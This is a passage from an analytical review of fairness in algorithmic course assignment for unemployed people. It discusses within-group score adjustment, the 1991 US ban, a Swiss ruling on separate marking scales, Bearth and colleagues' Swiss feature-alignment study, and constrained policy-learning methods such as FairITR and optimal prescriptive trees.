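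The National Academies illustrated this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters. Among those whose supervisors rated their work as good, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters had failed the test, so capable Black carpenters were much more likely to lose the chance of a referral. But a given test result also overstated the performance of Black carpenters. Among the carpenters who failed, 50% of the white ones and only 25% of the Black ones did good work. The committee noted that a test can avoid both problems only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same distribution of scores and performance. It gave more weight to the first problem because it believed a test's errors should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination.

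The committee estimated that the adjustment would make scores only slightly worse at predicting job performance. It assumed that the minority group scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average and that offices referred 20% of majority applicants. With raw scores, they would refer only 4% of minority applicants. With percentiles within groups, they would refer 20%, and the correlation between score and job performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overstated minority workers' performance somewhat, as the committee thought possible, the correlation would fall further, from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee added that the loss would matter more to an employer with ten or twenty suitable candidates for every job.

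This reasoning supports a smaller correction than alignment makes. To give equally capable workers the same chances, the committee calculated, an office should add to each minority score

$$(1 - r^2)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the gap between the group averages and $r$ is the correlation between the test and job performance. With $r = 0.3$, this is 91% of the gap, so converting to percentiles within groups was nearly right. With a far better test, say $r = 0.9$, it would be only 19%. The National Academies accordingly warned that the percentiles would overcompensate if the test became much more accurate. Feature alignment always removes the full gap, however well the feature predicts who benefits from a course. An office that wants to borrow the committee's argument would first have to show that the feature predicts poorly.

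Gottfredson rejected the argument even for a weak test. The errors affect low scorers of every race, as the committee had stressed, but the adjustment went to all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. The argument had also been about capable people with low scores, but the adjustment mainly helped the higher scorers in those groups, because offices refer people from the top of the list. She concluded that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding. Her criticism of who benefits is strong and also applies to alignment, since a group-specific threshold changes the outcome only for people near it. But she accepted that, for anyone who wants equal rates, ranking within groups is the race-conscious method that loses the least predictive power.

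The percentile tables had a practical problem because the service had built them from samples of people already working in various jobs, not from applicants for a particular job. The committee applied the tables to workers in 72 jobs, setting the cut-off so that half of the non-minority workers would pass. The median pass rate for minority workers was 55%, but the rate varied substantially between jobs. Thresholds from Swiss records could also give groups unequal pass rates if an office used them in a region or year with a different mix of job seekers.

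The committee also proposed showing employers each applicant's within-group percentile, with the group named, and their estimated chance of being an above-average worker. This would have made the system more open. At a correlation of 0.3, a Black and a white applicant both at the 50th percentile of their groups would have chances of 40% and 50%, respectively.

Under the second proposal, offices would refer everyone who qualified on either the ordinary ranking or the within-group ranking. In the committee's example, an employer with two openings asks for four applicants. The ordinary ranking selects three white applicants and one Black applicant, and the within-group ranking selects one white applicant and three Black applicants. The combined plan refers all six people on either list, so nobody loses a referral. This works only because an employer can interview two more people. An employment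 office with a fixed number of course places could not add two more.

### The ban of 1991

Two years after the report, Congress outlawed the practice. Gottfredson traces the ban to a dispute over an earlier civil rights bill, which the president had vetoed in 1990. The material accompanying that bill had included the committee's idea of fairness. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill agreed to prohibit score adjustments because they were trying to show that their bill did not impose quotas.

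Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 1991) prohibits adjusting the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also prohibits using "different cutoff scores" for such tests on those grounds. The ban therefore covers the method whether it ranks people within groups or gives each group its own threshold.

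The section applies only to selecting or referring people for employment or promotion, and to tests related to employment, which is narrower than its history might suggest. Assigning an unemployed person to a computer course is not obviously either kind of selection, and age and past earnings are not ordinary test scores. But the Act does bind employment agencies and certain joint committees of employers and unions that control training programmes. Section 107 is also broader in that it makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in any employment practice, even alongside other reasons. An American office therefore could not safely assume that separate earnings thresholds are legal just because earnings are not a test score.

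The same Act also confirmed that an employer can be liable for a practice that affects groups unequally, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC text therefore limits unequal results and also bans one direct way of equalising them. Gottfredson describes these two demands as contradictory for as long as the groups differ in the skills a job requires. An employer can still look for a different selection method with a smaller gap, but can't keep the test and move the cut-off for one group.

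### A Swiss ruling on separate marking scales

Bearth and colleagues' data come from Switzerland, where a legal precedent resembles their method, although it concerns school entrance exams. In the Swiss Federal Supreme Court case *108 Ia 22*, secondary schools in the canton of Vaud had marked girls and boys on separate scales to admit a predetermined share of each sex. Twelve girls who failed the June 1981 exams but would have passed on the boys' scale went to court.

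The cantonal government defended the scales as a way to protect equal opportunity. It argued that on a common scale, a girl would have had more than a 33% chance of admission and a boy barely more than 28%. It attributed the difference to girls' faster development at age ten or eleven, and said that a proper understanding of equality must take such differences into account.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled for the girls. It held that each pupil has an individual right to equal treatment, regardless of sex, and that the government had wrongly treated equal opportunity as a relation between two groups. The court accepted exceptions only where a biological or functional difference makes equal treatment impossible, as with the protection of mothers, and found that slightly different development at the age of ten did not qualify.

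When the schools became mixed in 1956, girls had been sent to sewing lessons while boys learned arithmetic, and the girls did worse in the exams. Separate scales then helped girls get in. Once both sexes followed the same curriculum, girls overtook boys, and the schools kept separate scales but now marked girls more strictly. Alignment would behave in the same way because it equalises the rates whichever group is ahead. A measure an office adopts to help women can later work against them without any change to the method.

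The ruling does not settle whether an employment office may use separate thresholds. It concerned a school place that every candidate wanted, whereas a vocational course and a computer course may be equally good. Cantonal law also gave pupils a certain right to admission if they met the conditions, and the disputed scales favoured boys, whom nobody described as victims of past discrimination. Still, the court's central argument, that the right is an individual one, applies directly to a woman who is not given a course that a man with the same record gets.

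The constitution has changed since the court's ruling, which applied an article adopted in 1981 under which men and women have equal rights and the law provides for their equality. The current Article 8, reproduced in the University of Lausanne's *Federal Constitution*, still gives men and women equal rights, but it requires the law to ensure their equality "both in law and in practice". A defender of separate thresholds could rely on the words "in practice", and an opponent could rely on the guarantee of equal rights. Bearth and colleagues cite the article's first paragraph, on equality before the law, as an example of a legal duty not to discriminate. That paragraph refers to every person, so it supports the individual view at least as much as the group view.

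Article 8 also prohibits discrimination on grounds that include origin, gender, age and language. Nationality is not listed, but the words "in particular" show that the list is not complete. The Swiss trees use age as an ordinary permitted feature even though it is a listed ground. The Gender Equality Act has prohibited gender discrimination in the workplace since 1996, according to the Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Federal Constitution and Gender Equality Act*. Neither text mentions separate thresholds for training places.

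The Vaud scales had a second defect, which an employment office could more easily avoid. They rested on an internal directive that the education department sent to head teachers in 1971, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court found that they had no basis in cantonal law. Group-specific thresholds that exist only as a setting in the office's software could face the same objection, whether or not they are fair.

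## The Swiss unemployment study

Bearth and colleagues tested feature alignment on administrative records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Aligning age, degree and past earnings removed most of the association between the assigned course and a job seeker's gender and nationality, while the expected time in work hardly changed. They conclude that, in this application, fairness can improve substantially with relatively little loss of expected time in work. In the main analysis, the loss was small partly because even the best decision tree for assigning courses did barely better than sending everyone to the same course.

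### The records and the four groups

According to Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2017), in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes*, the records combine unemployment insurance and social security data. They also include a survey of caseworkers and each caseworker's rating of how employable a client was. The rating makes unconfoundedness more plausible, because a caseworker's judgement of a client is among the factors most likely to influence both programme choice and the later outcome.

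Of the 238,902 people who registered in 2003, 100,120 are in the research dataset. The dataset covers people aged 24 to 55 who received unemployment benefits, according to *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, 2018). It leaves out people whose caseworker did not answer the survey and foreigners whose residence permit was valid for less than a year. The foreigners in the study are therefore more settled than foreign job seekers in general.

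Bearth and colleagues kept the 69,372 people in German-speaking cantons. To correct for non-participants who found work quickly, they predicted when each non-participant might have started a programme, and kept only people still unemployed on their actual or predicted start date. This left 64,262 people.

The six options were no programme, job search assistance, a vocational course, a computer course, a language course and an employment programme. The outcome was the number of months in work during the 31 months after the programme started.

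The sensitive attributes are gender and nationality (Swiss or foreign), which give four groups. Bearth and colleagues chose them because the Swiss authority that oversees the programmes promotes equal opportunities regardless of either. They also cite a pilot algorithm in Austria that ended quickly after public criticism over unequal treatment by gender and nationality.

The rule may use age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree. Bearth and colleagues left out the caseworker's rating because it is subjective.

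The researchers used 40% of the records to train a causal forest, a model that averages many trees to estimate each person's outcome under each option. They learned the policy trees on another 40% and evaluated them on the remaining 20%. From each part they dropped the 7% to 10% of people who had no adequate comparison group for some programme. This left 23,175 people for the forest, 23,742 for the policy trees and 11,860 for the evaluation. All policy trees had a depth of three, and each final branch had to contain at least about 790 people from the learning sample.

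### What the caseworkers had done

Caseworkers assigned no programme to 74.5% of the people in the evaluation sample and job search assistance to 19.7%. Only 1.3% took a vocational course and 1.4% a computer course. Yet these two courses had the highest average scores in the learning sample, with 17.3 months in work for vocational courses and 17.9 for computer courses. The averages were 15.8 months for language courses, 14.7 for employment programmes, 14.6 for no programme and 13.8 for job search assistance.

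Cramér's V between programme and group was 0.065 under the caseworkers' assignments. When programmes are rare, V can be close to zero, its value under equal treatment, even if the relative differences between groups are large. *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* (Knaus, 2020) analysed a very similar sample of 62,530 people, without the employment programme, and reported the share of women and foreigners in each programme. The next table gives approximate participation rates derived from those shares.

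| Programme | Women | Men | Foreigners | Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job search | 18.4% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| Vocational course | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Computer course | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Language course | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 1.3% |

Women were about twice as likely as men to take a computer course, and foreigners were more than three times as likely as Swiss citizens to take a language course. But Knaus estimated that, compared with no programme, a language course added 3.6 months in work for Swiss citizens and only 0.7 for foreigners. This result is hard to explain because the records do not show which language people were learning.

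### Policy value and disparity under each rule

The next table shows the results for the evaluation sample. The trees assign everyone to either the vocational course or the computer course.

| Rule | Months in work | Cramér's V | Sent to vocational course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 14.53 | 0.065 | 1.3% |
| Everyone to a computer course | 17.873 | 0 | 0% |
| Highest score for each person | 18.174 | 0.097 | 36.9% |
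| Highest aligned score for each person | 18.152 | 0.028 | 37.5% |
| Tree with gender and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 | 20.1% |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 17.882 | 0.266 | 11.5% |
| Tree, features aligned | 17.883 | 0.089 | 12.4% |
| Tree, scores aligned | 17.880 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| Tree, features and scores aligned | 17.883 | 0.090 | 18.1% |
| Readable tree, features aligned | 17.884 | 0.087 | 13.0% |
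| Readable tree, features and scores aligned | 17.882 | 0.077 | 19.2% |

Aligning the features cut V by two thirds compared with leaving out gender and nationality. Aligning only the scores had little effect. Converting the trees back into readable thresholds changed both policy value and V only slightly.

Bearth and colleagues do not report how often each group went to each course, but V gives an idea of the differences. Let $r_s$ be the share of group $s$ sent to the vocational course, $w_s$ the group's share of all job seekers, and $r$ the overall share sent there. With only two courses in use,

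$$V^2 = \frac{\sum_s w_s (r_s - r)^2}{r(1-r)},$$

so the typical distance between a group's rate and the overall rate is $V\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. (This is a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.)

| Tree | Overall vocational rate | Typical distance of a group's rate from it |
|---|---|---|
| With gender and nationality | 20.1% | 18.4 points |
| Without gender and nationality | 11.5% | 8.5 points |
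| Scores aligned | 14.5% | 8.7 points |
| Readable, features aligned | 13.0% | 2.9 points |
| Readable, features and scores aligned | 19.2% | 3.0 points |

A gap of three points is much smaller than one of 18, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.016 with 11,860 people in four groups. The last tree's V is 0.077, nearly five times that. A significance test rejects independence (p < 0.001), and the log Bayes factor of 23 is very strong evidence of dependence. The remaining gap most likely comes from combinations of features, because Bearth and colleagues aligned each feature separately.

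The researchers prefer the readable tree with both features and scores aligned, which has the lowest V of all the trees. The evidence for also aligning the scores is weak, because the two readable trees had almost the same V in the learning sample, 0.081 with only the features aligned and 0.079 with both.

The V values of 0.077 for the preferred tree and 0.065 for the caseworkers are not on the same scale, so the tree's higher value does not show that it treats the groups less equally than the caseworkers did. The divisor $C-1$ in the formula for V is three for the caseworkers, who used six options for four groups, and one for a tree that uses two courses. Without this division, the figures would be 0.113 for the caseworkers and 0.077 for the tree.

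### Thresholds in each group

Within each of the four groups, the preferred tree splits people first by degree and then by age and past earnings. It generally assigns people under 31 to the computer course. It assigns older people to that course if they earned more than a certain amount, and to the vocational course otherwise.

The age thresholds are similar in all four groups, but the thresholds for degrees and earnings differ substantially. They differ most between Swiss men and foreign women, which Bearth and colleagues think reflects differences in qualifications and earnings.

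Sending older people with low earnings to the vocational course is broadly consistent with Knaus's estimates. Each additional 10,000 francs of past earnings lowered the estimated benefit of a vocational course by 0.64 months and that of a computer course by 0.42 months. Each additional year of age raised the estimated benefits by 0.11 and 0.04 months, respectively.

These estimates hold gender and nationality constant, so earnings are not just a proxy for group membership. They use earnings in francs, whereas alignment uses a person's rank within the group. But the differences between the two courses are no larger than the statistical error, so the estimates are weak evidence about which course a person should take.

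### Partial alignment

Bearth and colleagues also learned trees from mixtures of the original and aligned values, raising the weight on the aligned values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the weight on the aligned features rose, V fell clearly and policy value stayed almost constant. When they mixed only the scores, V barely changed.

The test is less informative about degrees than about age and earnings, because degrees were never partially aligned in practice. The paper's code rounds every mixed feature to a whole number, so a degree keeps its original value when the weight is below one half and takes its aligned value when it is above.

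### Who gains and who loses

The average can stay the same even if many people gain or lose, so Bearth and colleagues compared each person's score under the preferred tree with their score under the tree without gender and nationality. They then used a clustering algorithm to group people by the size of the change.

| | Strong loss | Moderate loss | No change | Moderate gain | Strong gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
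| People | 185 | 392 | 10,688 | 399 | 196 |
| Average change in months | −2.16 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| Women | 54% | 58% | 43% | 52% | 58% |
| Swiss | 79% | 59% | 64% | 65% | 73% |
| Average age | 42 | 42 | 36 | 42 | 43 |
| Past earnings in francs | 25,671 | 27,756 | 43,965 | 27,246 | 28,049 |
| With a degree | 62% | 42% | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Living in a big city | 30% | 24% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

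In total, 4.9% of people lose about 1.4 months of expected work each and 5.0% gain about 1.3 months each, so the losses and gains nearly cancel out. The other 90.1% are in a cluster whose average does not change.

The people affected are older than the rest and had much lower earnings. Bearth and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly redistributes courses among people with a weak position in the labour market, rather than between weak and strong groups. They add that those affected are less likely to have a degree. This is true on average, but 62% of the people who lose most have one.

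The change helps some women and harms others. Women make up 57% of the losers and 54% of the gainers, compared with 43% of the unaffected cluster. Foreigners make up 35% of the losers and 32% of the gainers. If an office adopted the tree to help women, some low-earning women would still see their expected time in work fall.

The result depends on which assignment rule is used for comparison. Nobody could gain relative to the rule that gives each person their highest-scoring course, because that course is already their best estimated option.

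### How much there was to lose

Every tree in the study improves on the caseworkers' result by more than three months, but almost none of this gain comes from targeting. Sending everyone to a computer course accounts for 3.35 months of the best tree's 3.38-month gain. This helps because the course appears to work and three quarters of job seekers had received no programme.

The gain from targeting is the difference in policy value between a tree and assigning everyone to the computer course. Bearth and colleagues report the policy values but not this difference. Subtracting their figures gives 0.036 months for the tree with gender and nationality, or about one day of work in 31 months. No fairness requirement could reduce time in work by more than that, because an office could always assign everyone to the computer course, and that policy is perfectly action fair.

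The preferred tree beats the uniform course by only 0.009 months, about a quarter of a day. It loses three quarters of the gain from targeting, though that is less than one day per person. All the loss comes from leaving out gender and nationality, since the aligned trees do as well as the unaligned tree that cannot use them. To gain that quarter of a day, an office would have to maintain separate thresholds for four groups and run lotteries at some of those thresholds. If the office had enough places, the uniform course would be simpler and would give every group the same treatment.

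Making the rule readable may lower its policy value more than making it fair does. The rule that gives each person their highest-scoring option has a policy value of 18.174 months, 0.265 more than the best tree. But the true difference is probably smaller, because that rule selects the highest of several uncertain estimates for each person, and Bearth and colleagues use the same estimates to calculate its policy value.

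### Employment in the second and final years

The 31-month outcome includes the time people spend on the course, when they are not available for work. Bearth and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for months 13 to 24 and months 20 to 31. The trees now assigned between 41% and 56% of people to the vocational course, up from at most 20%. This suggests that the vocational course keeps people out of work for longer at first.

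Targeting is worth more for these outcomes. The differences in the next table again come from subtracting the published policy values.

| | All 31 months | Second year | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to a computer course | 17.873 | 7.734 | 7.756 |
| Tree with gender and nationality | 17.909 | 7.795 | 7.878 |
| Gain over the uniform course | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Readable tree, features and scores aligned | 17.882 | 7.776 | 7.860 |
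| Gain over the uniform course | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Share of the gain kept | 25% | 69% | 85% |

The final year best supports the claim that alignment only slightly reduces the gains from targeting. The tree with gender and nationality gains 3.7 days over the uniform course, and the aligned tree gains about half a day less. But 3.7 days in a year is a small gain, so the study does not show how much alignment would lose where targeting matters a great deal.

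Bearth and colleagues describe the loss for these two outcomes as slightly greater than in the main analysis. That is correct relative to the tree without gender and nationality, where the loss from alignment is 0.006 months in the second year and 0.012 in the final year. Relative to the tree that can use both attributes, the loss is smaller than in the main analysis, at 0.019 and 0.018 months instead of 0.027.

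The effect on fairness is also clearer, as the values of Cramér's V show.

| Tree | All 31 months | Second year | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gender and nationality | 0.459 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Without gender and nationality | 0.266 | 0.379 | 0.354 |
| Scores aligned | 0.248 | 0.367 | 0.369 |
| Features aligned | 0.089 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Readable, features and scores aligned | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.029 |

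For both later outcomes, leaving out gender and nationality increased the disparity and made the tree slightly less effective. Aligning the features separately reduced V to roughly the level that chance would produce if the rates were equal, although the main analysis shows that separate alignment does not guarantee this.

Making the final-year tree readable brought back a small disparity. With only the features aligned, V rose from 0.008 to 0.028, and the p-value fell from 0.857 to 0.028. With both aligned, the readable tree had a p-value of 0.018. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects independence for both readable trees but not for the original aligned tree. However, the log Bayes factor is −6 for both readable trees, which counts as strong evidence that treatment does not depend on the group. With so many people, a significance test can detect a gap too small to matter much. Here the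 typical distance from the overall vocational rate is about 1.4 percentage points.

Bearth and colleagues suggest that the lotteries at the thresholds caused the increase. Another possible cause is that their code evaluates the two kinds of tree differently. For the original aligned tree, it ranks the people in the evaluation sample against each other, which gives each feature nearly the same distribution in every group. For the readable tree, it applies thresholds from the learning sample to new people, whose earnings and ages are slightly different. An employment office would also apply existing thresholds to new people, so the results for the readable trees better indicate what it could expect.

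### How precise the estimates are

Differences of a few hundredths of a month are far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimated effects. Bearth and colleagues do not report standard errors for their policy values, but Knaus does in a similar analysis. He estimates an average of 18.16 months if everyone took a computer course, with a standard error of 0.43, about twelve times the 0.036-month gain from the best tree. A comparison of two rules is more precise than this standard error suggests if both assign most people to the same course, because errors that affect both rules then cancel out.

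Knaus also compared trees directly with assigning everyone to the same course, learning each tree on four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. Trees of depth three that could use gender, nationality, age, past earnings and the caseworker's rating did best. They did better than a computer course for everyone by 0.56 months (standard error 0.48). No tree was significantly better than assigning everyone to a computer course or everyone to a vocational course.

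One of these trees had a single split, which sent all men to the vocational course and all women to the computer course. This is a real case of the complete separation Bearth and colleagues warn about. On held-out data, trees of this depth did 0.09 months worse than assigning everyone to the computer course, with a standard error of 0.49, so separating the sexes completely brought no measurable benefit.

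Bearth and colleagues tested the trees on new people, but a further weakness of their evaluation is that these people's scores came from the same causal forest as the scores used for learning. If the forest overestimates the benefit of the vocational course for older low earners, the trees will assign them to it, and those assignments will count as successes in the evaluation. The forest had little data on the two courses, since only about 300 people in its training data had taken each one. The average score was 0.54 months higher for the computer course than for the vocational course, while Knaus estimated that it was 0.14 months ahead, with a standard error of about 0.4 for each course's average.

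These problems affect the policy values much more than the measures of disparity. Cramér's V depends only on which course the rule assigns to each person, which Bearth and colleagues can count exactly. The study is therefore good evidence that alignment made assignments more equal in this population, but weaker evidence about its effect on employment.

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024), another study of Swiss unemployment data, simulated an office that predicts who will become long-term unemployed and uses the predictions to allocate programmes. In these data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, as did 51.5% of foreigners and 35.7% of Swiss citizens. Requiring the predictions to satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity made the programmes less effective at reducing long-term unemployment and at closing the gender gap. An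 office therefore can't assume that equalising groups will reduce effectiveness only slightly just because it did so for these trees.

Bearth and colleagues also ignored budgets and the number of available places, to isolate the effects of fairness and readability. All their trees assign everyone to a course, but only 25.5% of people had actually been in a programme. The preferred tree sends 81% of job seekers to a computer course that 1.4% had taken, which would require nearly 60 times as many places. The course might help each participant less at that scale. With a realistic number of places, the office would also have to decide who gets into the computer course.

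## Fairness constraints on the rule itself

The alternative to aligning the features is to leave them unchanged and put a fairness constraint on the search. Chen and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(\pi) \le \tau,$$

where $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the groups' treatment rates and $\tau$ is the largest gap the office will tolerate. With $\tau = 0$ the rates must be exactly equal, which they think may be too strict in practice.

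### What a tolerance costs

This example uses the same ten job seekers as the example of aligned scores. The men had earned 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand francs and the women 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55 thousand. Everyone would work for 15 months after the computer course. After the vocational course, the five people in each group would work for 18, 16, 14, 13 and 12 months, from the lowest earner to the highest. The rule is a single earnings cut-off that ignores gender.

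| Tolerance | Who goes to vocational training | Men | Women | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | Anyone who earned up to 35 | 20% | 60% | 156 |
| 0.2 | Anyone who earned up to 50 | 60% | 80% | 154 |
| 0 | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 150 |

If the rule may also use gender, it can achieve the same equal treatment rates and total of 158 months as the rule with aligned earnings. The constraint applies to the treatment rates and not to the inputs, so a rule that may use the sensitive attribute can meet it with a smaller loss in overall outcomes. However, this requires separate thresholds for men and women, which raises the legal difficulties described earlier.

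### Why the problem is hard to solve

A rule gives each person one course or the other. Raising the cut-off from 41 to 49 thousand changes nobody's course, so policy value and the gap both stay the same. At 50 thousand one man switches, and the gap drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The usual way to train a neural network is to make small changes that improve the objective. Here most small changes have no effect, so they don't show which direction is better.

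The exhaustive tree search does not depend on small changes, but it optimises the two sides of each split separately. Under a limit on group rates, the best choice on one side depends on the choice on the other, because a left branch that sends too many women to vocational training is acceptable if the right branch sends too many men.

An alternative is to replace the limit with a penalty and maximise $V(\pi) - \lambda\,\Delta(\pi)$, where a larger weight $\lambda$ favours equal rates more strongly. This is often easier to compute but gives the office less control. In the example, with value measured in total months, a weight below 10 selects the first rule in the table, a weight between 10 and 20 selects the second, and a weight above 20 selects the third. If the best rule with a gap of 0.2 had yielded only 152 months, no weight would have selected it, although it would still have been the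 right choice for an office that tolerates a gap of 0.2.

### Training against an adversary

FairITR (ITR stands for "individualised treatment rule"), the method of Chen and colleagues, makes the problem smooth enough for a neural network and handles more than two treatments. It limits differences in treatments, not in outcomes. The network takes the sensitive attribute as an input, so the office has to know each person's group.

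The first step is to turn the search for the best rule into a classification problem. Maximising policy value is equivalent to minimising

$$E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{D \neq \pi(X,S)\}}{e_D(X,S)}\,Y\right].$$

For each person whose treatment differed from the one the rule assigns, this divides the outcome by the probability of the treatment they received, then adds up the results. The sum is low when the rule matches past assignments that turned out well.

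The indicator in this formula still jumps between 0 and 1, so the next step replaces it. For $K$ treatments, the network turns a person's features into a point $g(X,S)$ in $K-1$ dimensions. Each treatment has a fixed direction $w_d$. With three treatments, the directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The person gets the treatment with the highest value of $w_d \cdot g(X,S)$. In training, let $t$ be this value for the treatment the person actually received. In the experiments, the smooth replacement for the indicator was

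$$\ell(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - t & \text{if } t < 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+t} & \text{if } t \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

A small change in the network now changes the loss a little, so training can proceed in small steps.

Two further terms push the treatment rates together. An adversary, a second model, tries to predict the group from the network's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before its output. A covariance penalty grows when the outputs are correlated with the group. The full objective is

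$$\min_{\text{rule}} \max_{\text{adversary}} \; L_{\text{value}} + \alpha L_{\text{cov}} - \beta L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. FairPol, described earlier, also uses an adversary, but it hides the group in a first stage and learns the rule in a second. FairITR does both at once.

Chen and colleagues prove that at the ideal solution the hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups. Every rule computed from it then has equal rates, for the same reason as with jointly aligned features. The proof assumes an adversary that can detect any difference. The experiments used a linear adversary, which can detect only differences in averages. The covariance penalty also measures only such differences.

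Two groups can have the same average output and still receive a treatment at different rates. Suppose there are two treatments and people with a positive output get the first. Half of the men have an output of +1 and half have −1, while a quarter of the women have +3 and the rest have −1. Both groups average zero, but 50% of the men and 25% of the women get the first treatment. An office also can't set a tolerance for this gap directly, so it has to try several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and measure the gap that each produces.

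### How FairITR performed

The experiments covered three datasets:

- **Critical care**: 5,735 patients who did or did not receive a heart catheter within 24 hours of admission. The outcome was 30-day survival and the sensitive attribute was private health insurance.
- **Email**: 64,000 customers, randomly assigned to one of three marketing strategies. The outcome was a visit to the website and the sensitive attribute was a past purchase of women's merchandise.
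- **Stroke**: 19,435 patients, randomly assigned to one of four combinations of aspirin and heparin. The outcome was being alive and independent after six months, and the sensitive attribute was living in one of the 30 richest countries by GDP per head.

Chen and colleagues learned each rule on 60% of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Each cell below gives the policy value in per cent, followed by the total variation distance.

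| Method | Critical care | Email | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rule without fairness terms | 34.9; 0.099 | 18.4; 0.498 | 37.6; 0.224 |
| The same, sensitive attribute left out | 34.8; 0.108 | 18.3; 0.478 | 37.3; 0.076 |
| FairPol | 35.2; 0.026 | 18.3; 0.031 | 38.2; 0.058 |
| FairITR | 35.7; 0.012 | 18.3; 0.048 | 38.4; 0.037 |

Leaving out the sensitive attribute greatly reduced the gap in the stroke data, barely reduced it in the email data, and slightly increased it in the critical care data. FairITR reduced the gap by 83% to 90% compared with the first row, with almost no loss of policy value.

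The small loss is less impressive than it looks because targeting achieved little in the email data, so there was little to lose. Every method in the comparison had a policy value between 18.25% and 18.40%, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.4 points. The main Swiss result had the same problem.

FairPol is the only baseline that removes group information before learning the rule. Chen and colleagues kept its first stage but replaced the second with FairITR's type of rule, because the original second stage handles only two treatments. They did not test feature alignment.

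They take the results to suggest that optimising fairness and value together has an advantage, but the evidence is weak. FairPol had the smaller gap in one of the three datasets, and if the two methods' errors are independent, their gaps differ by less than 1.5 standard errors in every dataset.

In the email data, raising the weight $\alpha$ from 2 to 10 reduced the gap from just under 0.05 to about 0.02, but also lowered value somewhat. Raising $\beta$, the weight on the adversary, above 0.05 generally made the gap larger, possibly because training against a strong adversary becomes unstable.

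### Trees with exact limits

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* keeps the hard choice between treatments and uses integer programming, which optimises over variables that must be whole numbers. One set of 0-or-1 variables records which feature and cut-off the tree uses at each branching point, and a second set records the treatment at the end of each branch. A third set traces the path of each combination of features through the tree, and constraints force this path to follow the chosen splits. The program maximises the total score, such as the doubly robust score. If the solver runs to the end, it also proves that no other tree of the permitted depth scores higher on the records.

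People with identical features follow the same path, so the program needs only one set of path variables for all of them. With 32 ages, two degree statuses and ten earnings bands, the 23,742 people in the Swiss learning sample would fall into at most 640 combinations. Earnings must be grouped into bands because the method requires a finite list of values. In the paper's experiments, this grouping did not make the trees worse.

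A limit on disparity fits easily into this program. Let $z_{x,d}$ equal one if the tree gives treatment $d$ to people with features $x$. The difference between two groups' rates is then a weighted sum of these variables, and the office can require

$$\Bigl|\sum_x \bigl[P(x \mid S=1) - P(x \mid S=0)\bigr]\, z_{x,d}\Bigr| \le \delta \quad \text{for every treatment } d.$$

The weights come from the old records, so the finished tree does not have to use the sensitive attribute. A caseworker could apply it without asking about nationality, which is impossible with aligned features. An office could also add nationality to $x$ and allow separate branches for citizens and foreigners. In both cases, the fairness constraint applies to the treatments assigned.

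*Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) adds limits of this type to trees that predict an outcome, along with a conditional version that applies the limit separately among people who share a relevant characteristic. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) tested such trees on standard prediction datasets. For a given limit on disparity, the trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new data than the best complex models. They consistently came close to full parity, which the other methods rarely did. Because the trees predicted outcomes and did not assign treatments, the result does not show how much policy value a treatment rule would lose.

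The limit is guaranteed to hold only for the records used in the search. Suppose a tree sends 40% of 100 men and 40% of 100 women to vocational training. Because of sampling error alone, the population rates could easily differ by seven percentage points. The office therefore has to test a constrained tree on new people, just as it would test a tree learned from aligned features.

The other drawback is computing time. Learning an optimal tree is NP-complete, as *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Its method builds trees from complete paths, each running from the first split to a treatment, and can place fairness limits on these paths.

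ODTlearn, a free Python package, includes the prescriptive trees. Vossler, Aghaei and colleagues acknowledge in *ODTlearn* that integer programming is generally slower than specialised tree algorithms, especially with large datasets or deep trees. But they consider it more flexible, since the standard policy-tree software can't easily handle complex constraints. The package's built-in fairness options only cover classification trees, so an office that wanted a fair treatment rule would have to program the fairness constraint itself.

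### Putting the welfare of each group first

A strict limit can harm one group without helping the other. In the earlier language course example, the best rule with equal rates was to admit nobody, even though giving all the places to learners would have helped them without harming any native speaker.

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, rule out such results by considering fairness second. They first discard every rule that the office could replace with one that is better for one group and no worse for the other. They then choose the fairest of the remaining rules, which form the Pareto frontier. In the language example, the only rule on the frontier gives every place to a learner, so they would choose it even though a third of the learners and none of the native speakers attend.

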